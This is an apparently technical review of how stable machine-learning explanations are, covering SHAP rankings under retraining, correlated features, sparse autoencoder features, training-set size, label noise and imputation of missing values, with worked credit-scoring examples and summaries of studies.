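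Real features are rarely matched perfectly. Across retrained models, the gap between two features' importances has some mean $\Delta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the gap is approximately normal, the share of models that reverse the average order is about $\Phi(-\Delta/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share is 31 percent when $\Delta/\sigma$ is 0.5 and about 2 percent when it is 2. Caraker and colleagues compared the formula with measurements on 1,325 pairs of correlated features from six datasets. It was accurate when $\Delta/\sigma$ was above 0.5, but for smaller ratios it predicted an average reversal rate of 40 percent, while the measured rate was 18 percent.

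High correlation makes a ranking unstable only when the features are also similar in importance. In a breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements of cell nuclei, "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98 and almost equal importance (0.940 and 0.901). Their flip rate across pairs of retrained models was 48 percent. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but differ in importance, and their flip rate was 2 percent. In a set of 32,581 consumer loans, age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age contributes about three times as much. No unstable pairs were found in that dataset. The claim in the paper's subtitle that no ranking can have all three properties "under collinearity" is broader than these results support.

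### Why boosted trees can favour one feature

How far apart the attributions of two similar features will be in a single model depends on the training method, and the theorem does not specify it. The lasso tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and set the others to zero. A random forest trains its trees independently, so the features in a group get similar credit once there are many trees. Caraker and colleagues derived both results but did not test them in experiments.

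Gradient boosting builds trees one after another and fits each to the errors that the earlier trees left. Caraker and colleagues argue that the feature the first tree splits on gains a lasting advantage. Once a model has used $x_1$, only a fraction $1 - \rho^2$ of the variance of $x_2$ is new information. They assume that in each later round the full signal of $x_1$ competes with this reduced signal of $x_2$. Of $T$ splits, $x_1$ then gets $T/(2-\rho^2)$ and $x_2$ gets $(1-\rho^2)T/(2-\rho^2)$. If credit is proportional to the number of splits, the ratio is

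$$\frac{\varphi_1}{\varphi_2} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

At a correlation of 0.9 this is 5.26, or about 84 splits against 16 out of 100.

Unlike the impossibility theorem, this ratio rests on several modelling assumptions. The authors measured the split counts on simulated data with two groups of five correlated features:

| | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.10 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
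| Trees with one level of splits | 1.28 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Three levels | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Six levels | 1.65 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| Ten levels | 2.23 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

For trees with a single split, the formula needs a correction because one split of a normally distributed feature captures at most $2/\pi$, or 64 percent, of its variance. Multiplying $\rho^2$ by that fraction gives a ratio of 2.06 at a correlation of 0.9, close to the measured 1.99. For deeper trees, most of the imbalance is already present at a correlation of 0.3, so something other than correlation must cause it. Credit per split also varied between models, by 35 percent for single-split trees and 66 percent for trees with six levels.

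The assumption about later rounds is also doubtful. A tree that splits on $x_1$ removes more of the signal in $x_1$ than in $x_2$. In a purely linear version of boosting, this would favour $x_2$ in the next round, much as the lasso adds a second feature once the first is no longer more correlated with the residual. Part of the measured imbalance may be a selection effect. The feature chosen for the first split often happens to fit this sample slightly better, and it would tend to be chosen for later splits for the same reason.

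There is better evidence that credit becomes more concentrated as a boosted model grows. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) simulated five correlated features with equal true importance and varied the number of trees. The leading feature's share of the group's credit rose steadily as a single model grew, but stayed flat when they divided the same number of trees among independent models and averaged the results. In a related test at a correlation of 0.9, a model with about 15,000 trees had the least reproducible importances of all the methods they tried. Training a bigger model is therefore unlikely to settle which of two similar features matters more.

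### How common the instability is

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets, mostly from a standard benchmark collection. On each, they trained 20 boosted models that differed only in the random seed and computed SHAP importances on the same 500 rows. For every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, they compared which feature each model ranked as more important and defined the flip rate as the share of models in the minority. They counted a dataset as unstable if any such pair had a flip rate above 10 percent, meaning at least three of the 20 models disagreed with the rest. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68 percent) were unstable.

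The authors call 68 percent a conservative lower bound, because a sample of 20 models often misses a pair whose true flip rate is at the threshold. But the figure could also be too high, since a single flagged pair is enough to make a dataset count as unstable. By their calculation, a pair that only 5 percent of models reverse has a 7.5 percent chance of being flagged. With 50 such pairs, if they were independent, at least one would be flagged 98 percent of the time. This may partly explain why the rate was 35 percent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 percent for larger ones.

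The survey also did not require the unstable pair to be near the top of the ranking. In the German Credit data, the highlighted pair is type of job and telephone ownership, and neither is among the four leading features reported. So the survey shows that most benchmark datasets contain at least one unreliable comparison between features, but not that the leading reason is unreliable in 68 percent of them.

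A simulated lending example comes closer to what an applicant would notice. It used 10,000 generated applications with five correlated types of income, including salary and bonus, and three unrelated features. For 43.2 percent of the 6,602 applicants whom the bank would refuse, the top reason for refusal depended on which of 25 retrained models the bank used. But the dataset was built to contain several similar features, so this figure is weak evidence about real lenders.

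Fixing the random seed makes the explanation repeatable, but the ranking of features is no less arbitrary. When Caraker and colleagues switched off the random sampling of rows and columns, 50 boosted models trained on the breast cancer data gave identical rankings. But when they kept the seed fixed and trained each model on a different 80 percent of the rows, the ranking was unstable for 45 of the 435 pairs of features.

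### Must explanations of different models agree?

One can accept the theorem without accepting that explanations should be stable. If one model uses $x_1$ and another uses $x_2$, their explanations should differ, and each can be correct for its own model. In practice, if an applicant corrects an error in her credit bureau record, and this lowers $x_2$ but leaves $x_1$ unchanged, her predicted loss will fall under the second model and stay the same under the first. An explanation that attributed the prediction equally to both features would be wrong for both models.

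This reply works when the question is about one particular model. An engineer who wants to know why the deployed model failed on a case needs to know which features that model uses. An applicant who asks why the bank turned her down is also asking about the model that made the decision, not about others the bank might have trained.

The reply fails when someone uses the explanation to draw a conclusion about more than the model. A medical researcher who reports that tumour perimeter matters more than tumour area makes a claim about tumours, and retraining the model would reverse that ranking about half the time. Caraker and colleagues list four pairs of measurements that published studies of the breast cancer data had ranked, and found flip rates between 28 and 48 percent. The reply also fails for an applicant who acts on the explanation and reapplies after the lender retrains the model,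 or for a regulator who wants to know what the lender's models generally rely on.

Legal notices that give the reasons for a refusal are a harder case. Caraker and colleagues object that the stated reason may depend on the seed. The notice can still describe the decision accurately, but the bank's choice of model was partly arbitrary. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set. However, the decision itself also comes from that arbitrary member. When Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 image classifiers, at least two of the near-best models disagreed on the label for up to about half of the test images. An applicant has a more serious complaint if the refusal itself depends on the seed than if only the stated reason does.

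Often the bank can avoid the conflict by giving up completeness. In the two-feature example, all three models agree that debt accounts for the whole prediction. A notice that gave "your level of debt" as the reason would be true under each of them, while one that chose between the two measures would not. (Averaging attributions over many retrained models leads to a similar result, because matched features end up nearly tied.)

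### Does more data remove the disagreement?

Thackshanaramana (2026) argues in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* that as the data grow, models of the same type should converge on the same explanation, while models of different types keep disagreeing. In 35.4 percent of 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets, two models that made the same yes-or-no predictions had SHAP rankings with a correlation below 0.5. Tree models agreed well with each other but much less with linear models. One reason is that a linear model cannot represent interactions, such as experience counting for more among educated workers, so it spreads their effect over the separate features. Also, two models can make the same yes-or-no predictions but give quite different probabilities, so their attributions can differ too.

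This can be true even if the order of matched features remains a coin flip with infinite data, as Caraker and colleagues write, because their claim is about order and this one is about values. In the debt example with a correlation of 0.99, the average of the two features has the lowest loss. With enough data, a suitable training method will get close to that model every time, and both attributions for the applicant will approach 1. Which of the two is slightly larger will still vary at random, but the gap will be too small to matter. With exact copies, by contrast, all three models fit equally well no matter how much data there is.

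### Neural networks and language models

Neural networks have many more parameters than a boosted model of a small table, so they should have more ways to reach the same accuracy. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 networks on the breast cancer data and found a flip rate above 10 percent for 87 percent of feature pairs, compared with 37 percent for boosted trees. To check how much of this came from the explainer, they ran SHAP 20 times on one fixed network with different background rows. Only 11 percent of pairs were unstable with 50 rows, and 4 percent with 200. Most of the instability therefore came from differences between the trained networks.

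Apicella and colleagues separated three sources of training randomness: the starting weights, the order of the training data, and dropout (switching off random units during training). For each source, they trained 100 networks and compared attributions between near-best models that predicted the same class. On three tabular datasets, changing the starting weights generally led to the lowest top-k overlap. It also produced the fewest near-best models in many settings, because accuracy varied more from run to run. The size of the Rashomon set is therefore not a reliable indicator of whether explanations will disagree. The three sources differed much less on images, but the image networks also had a different design, so either the data or the design could be responsible.

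The stability of a text classifier's explanations under retraining depends heavily on whether a few words are enough to determine the answer. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 copies of a language model on each of several datasets, changing only the random seed. They kept the copies with equivalent accuracy and the texts that all of these copies classified the same way. They explained the classifications with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network to the words and involves no random draws. For each text, they measured how well each model's explanation correlated with the average explanation of the others.

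In the simplest task, the models had to separate ten-word sentences containing "John" from the same sentences with "James". Explanations were almost perfectly stable and highlighted the name. In a second version, a random word replaced "James", so only the absence of "John" marked the second class. The models could still learn the task perfectly, but the correlation for that class fell to about 0.7. The method can assign relevance only to words in the text, but the deciding fact here was a missing word. The relevance was spread thinly over the sentence, so small differences between models had more effect on the pattern.

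Real tasks showed a similar contrast. Explanations were more stable for classifiers that separated astrophysics abstracts from number theory abstracts (99.8 percent accuracy) than for those that separated French news reports from opinion pieces (about 96 percent). The paper suggests that this is because the scientific fields have more distinctive vocabulary, but the texts also differed in length and language, so the cause is uncertain.

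### When the explainer itself is trained

A sparse autoencoder adds training randomness even when the model under study never changes. It is a small network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$\hat h = b + \sum_i z_i e_i$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector, $\hat h$ is its reconstruction, $b$ is a constant vector, each $e_i$ is a learned direction, and most of the strengths $z_i$ are zero. Researchers call each direction a feature and infer its meaning from the texts that activate it. Some have hoped that these features are the model's actual units of computation.

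Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible. A feature counted as shared if pairing by incoming weights and pairing by outgoing weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case (1 means the same direction, and 0 means perpendicular). For the language model Llama 3 8B and a dictionary of 131,000 features, only 30 percent of features were shared. For a much smaller model, Pythia 160M, and 32,000 features, 42 percent were shared, and about 35 percent appeared in only one of nine runs.

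Many of the features that did not recur still had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description was a good predictor of when it would be active, but its closest match in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. A convincing description is therefore poor evidence that another run would find the same feature.

These percentages give every feature equal weight, but some features matter more than others. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature had a close match in the other runs. About 52 percent of features recurred in at least 95 percent of runs, and about 10 percent recurred in at most 5 percent. These figures are not directly comparable with the 30 and 42 percent, because the model and matching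 rule were different. Gerasimov and colleagues then tested the effect of deleting features, removing four unstable ones for every stable one because the unstable ones were active less often. Even so, removing unstable features barely affected the reconstruction and only modestly worsened the language model's predictions, while removing stable ones did much more harm. The recurring features thus carry most of the signal. The unstable ones more often responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation.

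The unstable features differed individually from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space, so they were not pure noise either. This resembles the example of the two measures of debt, where the models give the same total but divide it differently. One simulation had 20 true features in a single plane, along with 80 ordinary ones. The autoencoders recovered the ordinary features almost every time, but a feature in the plane recurred in only about a quarter of runs, because many sets of directions describe the same plane. The simulation shows that this mechanism is possible, but it doesn't show that the mechanism accounts for every unstable feature in GPT-2.

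The type of autoencoder also affects how stable the features are. The widely used TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of active features, left about 10 percent of features unstable. An older design that penalizes the total activation left less than 1 percent unstable, but at similar sparsity it explained only 83 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 89 percent for TopK. Even after longer training, on ten billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 8 percent of the TopK features were still unstable.

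An autoencoder can also reconstruct well before its features have stopped changing with more data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on smaller amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on the model Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was close to the reference with 5 million tokens, but only 2 percent of the features matched it. With 50 million tokens, 29 percent did. The paper proves that the features must converge as data grow if, among other conditions, all the best solutions contain the same features. The results from GPT-2 suggest that the best solutions often differ in some of their features, in which case even a second run on all 500 million tokens would not match the reference completely.

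## How much training data does a stable explanation need?

The amount of training data needed depends mainly on how much the features differ in importance and how noisy the data are. A few hundred rows can be enough to rank two features that clearly differ in importance, but two equally important features may swap ranks no matter how many rows the bank collects.

### Why more rows usually help

Data can distinguish two models only if their losses differ by more than the sampling noise. In the example with two measures of debt, the one-feature models' extra error of 0.005 was barely larger than its standard error with 1,000 cases. With 100 cases, the standard error would be 0.014, far too large to tell the models apart. With 10,000, it would be 0.0014, usually small enough to rule out the one-feature models. With more cases, fewer models remain plausible, and their explanations tend to be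 more alike.

The same reasoning applies to the order of two features. Suppose the debt ratio is truly more important than loan duration by 0.1, and a model trained on $n$ borrowers estimates this gap with a standard error of $1.5/\sqrt{n}$. By the normal approximation used earlier, the chance that a model reverses the order is

$$p = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.1}{1.5/\sqrt{n}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{n}}{15}\right)$$

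This is about 25 percent with 100 rows and 2 percent with 1,000. Two models trained on separate samples disagree when exactly one of them reverses the order, which has probability $2p(1-p)$, or 38 and 3 percent. Smaller gaps need far more data:

| Training rows | Disagreement, gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.03 | No gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38% | 49% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 39% | 50% |
| 4,000 | under 0.1% | 18% | 50% |
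| 16,000 | under 0.1% | 1% | 50% |

The number of rows needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. Reducing the chance of a reversal to 5 percent takes about 610 rows for a gap of 0.1 and about 6,800 for a gap of 0.03. A single dataset usually contains both pairs with large gaps and pairs with small ones, so part of a ranking can be stable while another part is still close to random.

### Where the figure of 128 rows comes from

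*Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of this question. It used five public datasets: COMPAS, German Credit, a diabetes dataset, the Framingham Heart Study and a small dataset called Student. For each dataset, the researchers picked the three best of 17 types of model, none of them a neural network, and trained them on 16 rows, then kept doubling the number of rows up to the full training set. At each size they used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the rows into ten parts and trains ten times, leaving out a different part each time. They then compared the ten models' SHAP values on a fixed test set.

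Explanations varied a lot with fewer than 128 rows and generally became more consistent as the number of rows increased. This threshold is approximate, because the sample sizes doubled at each step, and the paper's conclusion gives it as 100. The rank correlation between sample size and agreement was 0.89 for COMPAS, 0.46 for diabetes and 0.41 for Framingham. After correction for multiple tests, only the COMPAS result was statistically significant, although the tests for the other two had little power. In all three datasets, the models' explanations also moved significantly closer to a consensus as sample size increased. The consensus was defined as the average SHAP values of all the models at the largest size. Some of this convergence is expected anyway, because larger subsets share more rows with the full training set.

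German Credit showed no significant trend (a correlation of 0.08), but its models had hardly learned anything. They were 50 to 65 percent accurate, while labeling every applicant in the dataset a good risk would be 70 percent accurate. On the Student data, explanations agreed even with very small training sets. That dataset has only 100 rows, so 128 rows can't be a general minimum. Its models were 96 to 100 percent accurate, which suggests that a few features determine the label and matter much more than the others.

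Explanations from poor models trained on tiny samples sometimes agreed closely. Poiret and colleagues compare this to false confidence, but the test's design may be partly responsible. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share about 89 percent of their rows. With 16 rows, each training set leaves out only one or two, so all ten models can pick up the same accidental pattern. In the worked example, if two samples of 100 shared 89 rows, the disagreement would fall from 38 to about 12 percent, though neither ranking would be more accurate. Cross-validation therefore understates how much an explanation would change with a fresh sample of borrowers.

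### A larger test with separate samples

Chen, Ooi and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, avoided the overlap by training models on separate halves of their data. They used brain scans of 5,260 children to measure the strength of 87,571 connections between brain regions, and from these predicted 36 scores for cognition, personality and mental health. They split the children in half in 126 different ways, trained a model on each half, and measured how well the two sets of feature importances agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical. They repeated this with sample sizes from 200 children up to the full halves of about 2,630. The task was regression, but the statistical problem is the same for a classifier.

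Agreement rose with sample size for every measure of importance, but some measures reached much higher agreement than others. For the most reliable linear method, agreement between the models' weights was only 0.16 for cognition, even with 2,630 children per half. When the researchers instead used the covariance between each feature and the model's predictions (the Haufe transform), agreement was 0.75 for cognition, 0.57 for personality and 0.53 for mental health. The covariances were more reliable with 200 children than the weights were with 2,630.

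The two measures of debt show why. At a correlation of 0.99, a model that uses only $x_1$ has weights of (1, 0), and one that uses only $x_2$ has weights of (0, 1), but the covariances with their predictions are almost the same, at (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1). With more features than children, many sets of weights fit the data, but they can still give similar predictions and therefore similar covariances. Covariances are more stable, but they measure something different from weights. They describe how a feature varies with the prediction across the data, so $x_2$ gets a high score even if the model ignores it.

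Chen, Ooi and colleagues also found that the scores they could predict more accurately had more reliable importances. Across the 36 scores, the correlation between accuracy and reliability was 0.97 for the weights and 0.78 for the covariances. One would expect this if a stronger signal widens the gaps between features relative to the noise. But in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) found no association between accuracy and the stability of importance rankings. They tested many methods, including several for neural networks, on benchmark tables of very different sizes, with 100 random splits of each. On one genetic dataset, a random forest's permutation importances (the loss of accuracy when one feature is shuffled) had an average overlap above 0.9 between splits, while all the other methods had an average overlap below 0.3.

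The two results are compatible. The 36 scores had the same features and the same children, so they differed mainly in signal strength. The benchmark datasets also differed in the number of features, the number of rows and the correlations between columns. A bank therefore can't conclude from good accuracy that it has enough data for a stable ranking.

### Neural networks

Random starting weights also make neural networks' explanations vary, and more training data may not remove this variation. If the starting weights contributed a standard deviation of 0.1 to the estimated gap in the worked example, about 16 percent of networks would reverse the order even with unlimited data. Thackshanaramana found signs of this variation. Among pairs of neural networks that made the same predictions, 34.4 percent had SHAP rankings with a correlation below 0.5, compared with 10.0 percent of tree-model pairs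 and 6.7 percent of linear-model pairs.

With very little data, an explanation can depend more on the network's starting weights than on which samples it was trained on. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) trained networks on molecular measurements of heat-stressed corals and selected features by the size of the network's gradients. When only the random seed for the starting weights changed, the selected features overlapped no more than random choices would, with a stability index of 0.00 to 0.06. When the seed stayed fixed and the training samples changed, the index was 0.13 to 0.30. A t-test on the same data selected identical features for every seed, but only because it uses no randomness.

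Most of the evidence on larger networks concerns predictions, not explanations. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) trained ten models on each dataset and found that their predictions agreed more as the dataset grew. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) found a moderate correlation of 0.41 between training size and the consistency of predictions across seeds. However, the tasks it compared also varied in difficulty, and some with large training sets still gave unstable results. More consistent predictions make explanations more likely to agree but don't guarantee it. Apicella and colleagues measured explanations directly but kept the number of rows fixed, so there is still little basis for setting a minimum number of rows for a neural network.

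### Training rows and background rows

More training rows reduce the differences between retrained models, while more background rows reduce the noise in SHAP's explanation of any one model. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining mattered more on small datasets and the background mattered more on large ones, which is consistent with this.

If a study changes the sizes of the training set and the SHAP background set together, we can't tell which change made the explanations more stable. Ihalapathirana, Chandra and colleagues (2024), in *Influence of Data Characteristics on Machine Learning Classification Performance*, used records of about 7,100 diabetes patients to predict who would have poor blood sugar control. They trained a linear model, boosted trees and a neural network on between 10 and 100 percent of the records, using the same subset for training and as the background each time.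 SHAP identified the most important of the five features fairly consistently, but the order of the others kept changing with the size of the data. The paper reports that SHAP values varied less in larger datasets, although the variances it prints for one feature increase with dataset size, probably because they are listed in reverse.

The study also varied the balance between the classes. Only about 8 percent of the patients had poor control, so the researchers added synthetic patients, made by interpolating between real ones, until the classes were equal, and then repeated every test. SHAP values varied less with balanced data. But balancing also nearly doubled the number of rows, and interpolated patients resemble the ones they came from, so some of the improvement may not reflect new information about the disease.

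Here too, higher accuracy did not mean more stable explanations. The linear model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) was 0.881 with 10 percent of the balanced data and 0.858 with all of it. Someone who chose the amount of data by accuracy alone would have stopped at 10 percent, where the SHAP values were less stable.

*An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) varied the size of the background data for a neural network trained on intensive-care records. Like Hwang and colleagues, it found that larger backgrounds help, and it recommends using as many rows as computing time allows. A larger background explains a given model more precisely, but it doesn't make up for a small training set, because the model itself might have been quite different if trained on other patients.

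The number of cases explained also matters when SHAP values are averaged into an overall ranking. In *φ-Table* (2025), explaining 300 cases instead of 100 narrowed the confidence intervals around each feature's estimated effect. It barely changed how well a linear summary of the top five features matched the model, because more cases can't correct a summary that is too simple.

### When more data does not help

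Two cases have already come up: matched features keep changing places at any sample size, and models of different types can go on disagreeing.

A bias that recurs in every new row is more dangerous, because the explanation becomes more stable while remaining wrong about the world. Chen, Ooi and colleagues split the expected error of a set of importances into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\varphi^* - \hat\varphi\|^2 = \|\varphi^* - \bar\varphi\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|\bar\varphi - \hat\varphi\|^2$$

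Here $\varphi^*$ is the vector of true importances, $\hat\varphi$ is the estimate from one sample, and $\bar\varphi$ is the average estimate over all possible samples. More rows shrink the last term, which measures instability, but may not change the term before it.

Suppose the bank's staff record a default after one missed payment on long loans but after three on short ones, and this inflates the apparent importance of loan duration by 0.2. The true gap of 0.1 in favour of the debt ratio then looks like a gap of 0.1 in favour of duration. The share of models that still show the true order would fall from 25 percent with 100 rows to 2 percent with 1,000. A stability test would show a clear improvement because more of the models agree, even though they agree on the wrong order.

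Rankings of training examples may be another exception. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that noise in the estimated influence of single examples at first increased with the size of the training set. The paper's explanation is that a larger set can be divided into training batches in more ways. Each example also has less influence in a larger set, so the same amount of training noise hides that influence more easily.

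### Drawing a learning curve for explanations

No general minimum exists, so a bank has to measure how its own explanations change with sample size. Poiret and colleagues compare this to a power analysis, which researchers use to calculate how many subjects a trial needs. The bank sets aside fixed sets of cases to explain and background rows. It then chooses training sizes that double, such as 125, 250 and 500. At each size, it draws two samples with no rows in common, trains a model on each, and records how often the two models' explanations rank pairs of features in a different order. It repeats this many times and plots the average disagreement against the number of training rows.

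For the three pairs of features in the table, the average disagreement would be 45 percent with 125 rows. It would fall by roughly four or five points with each doubling up to 8,000 rows, then level off at 17 percent. All of the remaining disagreement comes from the pair with no gap. A plot of disagreement against the number of rows shows where more rows stop helping and how much instability they can't remove. The important pairs are worth plotting separately, because the average can still be falling long after the pair that matters to applicants has settled.

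A curve can also flatten because the bank has measured only a few samples at each size, so the bank should compare the gain from another doubling with the variation between repeats. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* gives an example from a hospital warning system, where the average overlap of the top five features rose from 0.776 with 25 background rows to 0.869 with 100, rose only 0.013 more with 200, and fell with 500. Larger random backgrounds shouldn't make explanations less consistent, so the fall is probably noise from using only ten redraws per size. Most of the gain had come by 100 rows.

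Reusing rows can make the end of the curve misleading. If the bank draws both samples from the same 1,000 borrowers, two samples of 900 must share at least 800 of them, and agreement will rise even if the explanations haven't converged. Samples without shared rows avoid this problem, but the curve then stops at half the available data.

If it is still falling there, the bank can extrapolate roughly. A pair that 25 percent of models reverse at 100 rows has a gap of about 0.67 standard errors. Reducing reversals to 5 percent requires a gap of 1.64 standard errors, which takes about six times as many rows. This assumes that the noise keeps shrinking with the square root of the sample size, which it won't if much of the noise comes from random starting weights.

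## What do wrong labels, missing values and rare classes do to explanations?

A training set can hold much less information than its number of rows suggests. In loan data, for example, staff may have recorded some outcomes wrongly, applicants may have left questions blank, and only a handful of borrowers may have defaulted. Each of these problems lets models differ more in which features matter to their predictions. The usual repairs, such as filling gaps with averages or adding artificial defaulters, also change the data and can alter the explanations.

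### Wrong labels

Suppose a bank records the wrong outcome for a random share $q$ of its loans. A model that is wrong about a share $L$ of borrowers then has an apparent error rate of

$$L_q = L + q(1 - 2L)$$

because some of its correct predictions now count as errors and some of its errors count as correct. The difference between two models' error rates shrinks by the factor $1-2q$. Take two models with error rates of 5 and 7 percent that disagree about 10 percent of borrowers. On 1,000 test cases, the difference of two points is about two standard errors. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the error rates become 27.5 and 28.5 percent, and the difference is only one standard error. The bank would need four times as many cases to tell the models apart as reliably as before.

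*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that label noise leads analysts to simpler model classes with a higher Rashomon ratio, the share of all models in a class that belong to the Rashomon set. The paper first proves that label noise makes the loss vary more from case to case. For the better of the two models above, the variance rises from 0.05 to 0.20. Under a standard type of bound, higher variance allows a larger gap between a model's error on the training data and on new data. An analyst who notices this gap in cross-validation will switch to simpler models, such as shallower decision trees. In a simpler class, a larger share of the models comes close to the best one.

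The experiments support the later steps. When the researchers added noise to four datasets, cross-validation selected shallower trees. On 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio was higher for simpler classes of trees or linear models. The researchers also prove this last step for decision trees, under assumptions about the quality of the features and leaves.

But a higher Rashomon ratio does not imply a wider range of explanations. A simpler class contains far fewer models, so it may have fewer near-optimal ones even if they make up a larger share. Semenova and colleagues prove that in ridge regression, random noise in the features acts like a stronger penalty on the coefficients and raises the ratio. With one feature of variance 1, a maximum loss of 1 and a margin of 0.01, raising the penalty from 0.1 to 1 increases the ratio from about 3 percent to 7 percent. But it also shrinks the maximum distance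 between a near-optimal coefficient and the best one from 0.095 to 0.071, so the models' explanations would be more alike.

A second experiment in the same paper is more relevant to explanations because it kept the class of models fixed. For 12 datasets, Semenova and colleagues flipped up to 25 percent of the labels and listed every near-optimal decision tree with at most four levels. On average, more noise led to more such trees and more distinct sets of predictions among them. In most datasets, the trees' predictions also differed more from each other. But the experiment did not compute attributions, and how much trees differ in their predictions does not determine how much they differ in the features they use. Semenova and colleagues also acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets is mostly experimental, and that the results for classifiers may not hold for losses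 that depend on the predicted score.

Models trained on credit data can perform almost equally well while relying on different features. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared several types of model on data from the credit scoring company FICO, and the best was only 74 percent accurate. Shuffling an external risk score raised the loss of boosted trees by 18 percent, but that of an additive risk model by only 1 percent. Shuffling the share of revolving credit in use raised the loss of logistic regression by 23 percent and left the additive model's loss unchanged. The outcomes in this dataset are hard to predict, which fits the argument, but the researchers did not vary the noise, and the models were of different types.

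Label noise can also make rankings unstable more directly, by shrinking the gaps between features. When labels are flipped at random with probability $q$, each feature's covariance with the label is multiplied by $1-2q$, and so are the gaps between features. In the earlier example with 1,000 borrowers, about 2 percent of models reversed a gap of 0.1 between the debt ratio and loan duration. If a quarter of the labels were flipped, the gap would be 0.05, and about 15 percent of models would reverse it if the sampling noise stayed the same. Errors that depend on a feature can instead make models agree on the wrong order, as shown earlier.

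Feature attributions are of little use for finding wrong labels. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to distinguish birds from dogs after flipping the labels of 10 percent of the training images. They compared this network's attribution maps for the mislabelled images with those from a network trained with the correct labels. The two maps looked similar for every method tested, including gradient maps, LIME and SHAP, with similarity scores from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical.

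This is probably because the network relies on the animal whichever label it has learned for the picture. In a two-class network, the probabilities of bird and dog add up to 1, so a gradient map that shows only the size of the slopes is the same for both classes. The result is also weak evidence that a moderate number of random label errors can leave explanations intact when the classes are easy to tell apart. The network was still 88 percent accurate on test images, compared with 94 percent for one trained on correct labels.

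Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs with a model's predictions and attribution maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. Models trained on wrong labels got median ratings of 1 or 2 out of 5, compared with 3 or 4 for normal models. But the testers overwhelmingly judged the models by their wrong predictions, not by the maps.

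### Missing values

Many models can't handle missing values, so analysts fill them in before training, which is called imputation. The simplest method uses the feature's average. In a linear model, the filled-in value then gets a SHAP attribution of zero, because it does not differ from the average. *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a regression with one feature.

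Suppose the refused applicant had left the question about savings blank. The bank would enter the average of £8,000, and her score would fall from 0.58 to 0.28. The bank would still refuse her, but low savings would no longer be among the reasons. If she had left out her debt ratio instead, the largest contribution to her score would disappear and the score would be −0.02, just low enough for her to get the loan. In both cases the explanation would be faithful to the model, which received an average value, but it would not show that the bank lacked the information.

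Missing values in the training data can change the model itself. In the example with two measures of debt, suppose losses depend only on $x_1$, which has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_2$. With complete data, a linear model learns coefficients of 1 and 0. If a random fifth of the $x_1$ values are missing and the bank replaces them with the average, the best-fitting coefficients are about 0.54 and 0.51. In the filled rows, only $x_2$ carries information about debt, so the model learns to use it for everyone. A borrower with a value of 2 on both measures and no missing data would get attributions of 1.08 and 1.02 instead of 2 and 0.

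A better imputation method can prevent this. If the bank fills each gap with $0.9x_2$, the value that $x_2$ predicts, the coefficients return to 1 and 0. In this example, the explanation depends on whether the imputation preserves the relationship between the features.

To test several methods of filling in missing values, Vo and colleagues deleted values at random from complete datasets. The methods included MissForest, which predicts missing values with random forests, and DIMV, which predicts them from the linear relationships between features, much as in the example above. For a dataset of California house prices, the researchers filled the gaps, trained a linear regression, and compared its SHAP values with those of one trained on the complete data.

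| Imputation method | Prediction error, 20% missing | SHAP error, 20% missing | Prediction error, 80% missing | SHAP error, 80% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| missForest | 0.174 | 0.061 | 0.233 | 0.098 |
| DIMV | 0.239 | 0.054 | 0.260 | 0.073 |
| Average | 0.254 | 0.175 | 0.243 | 0.136 |

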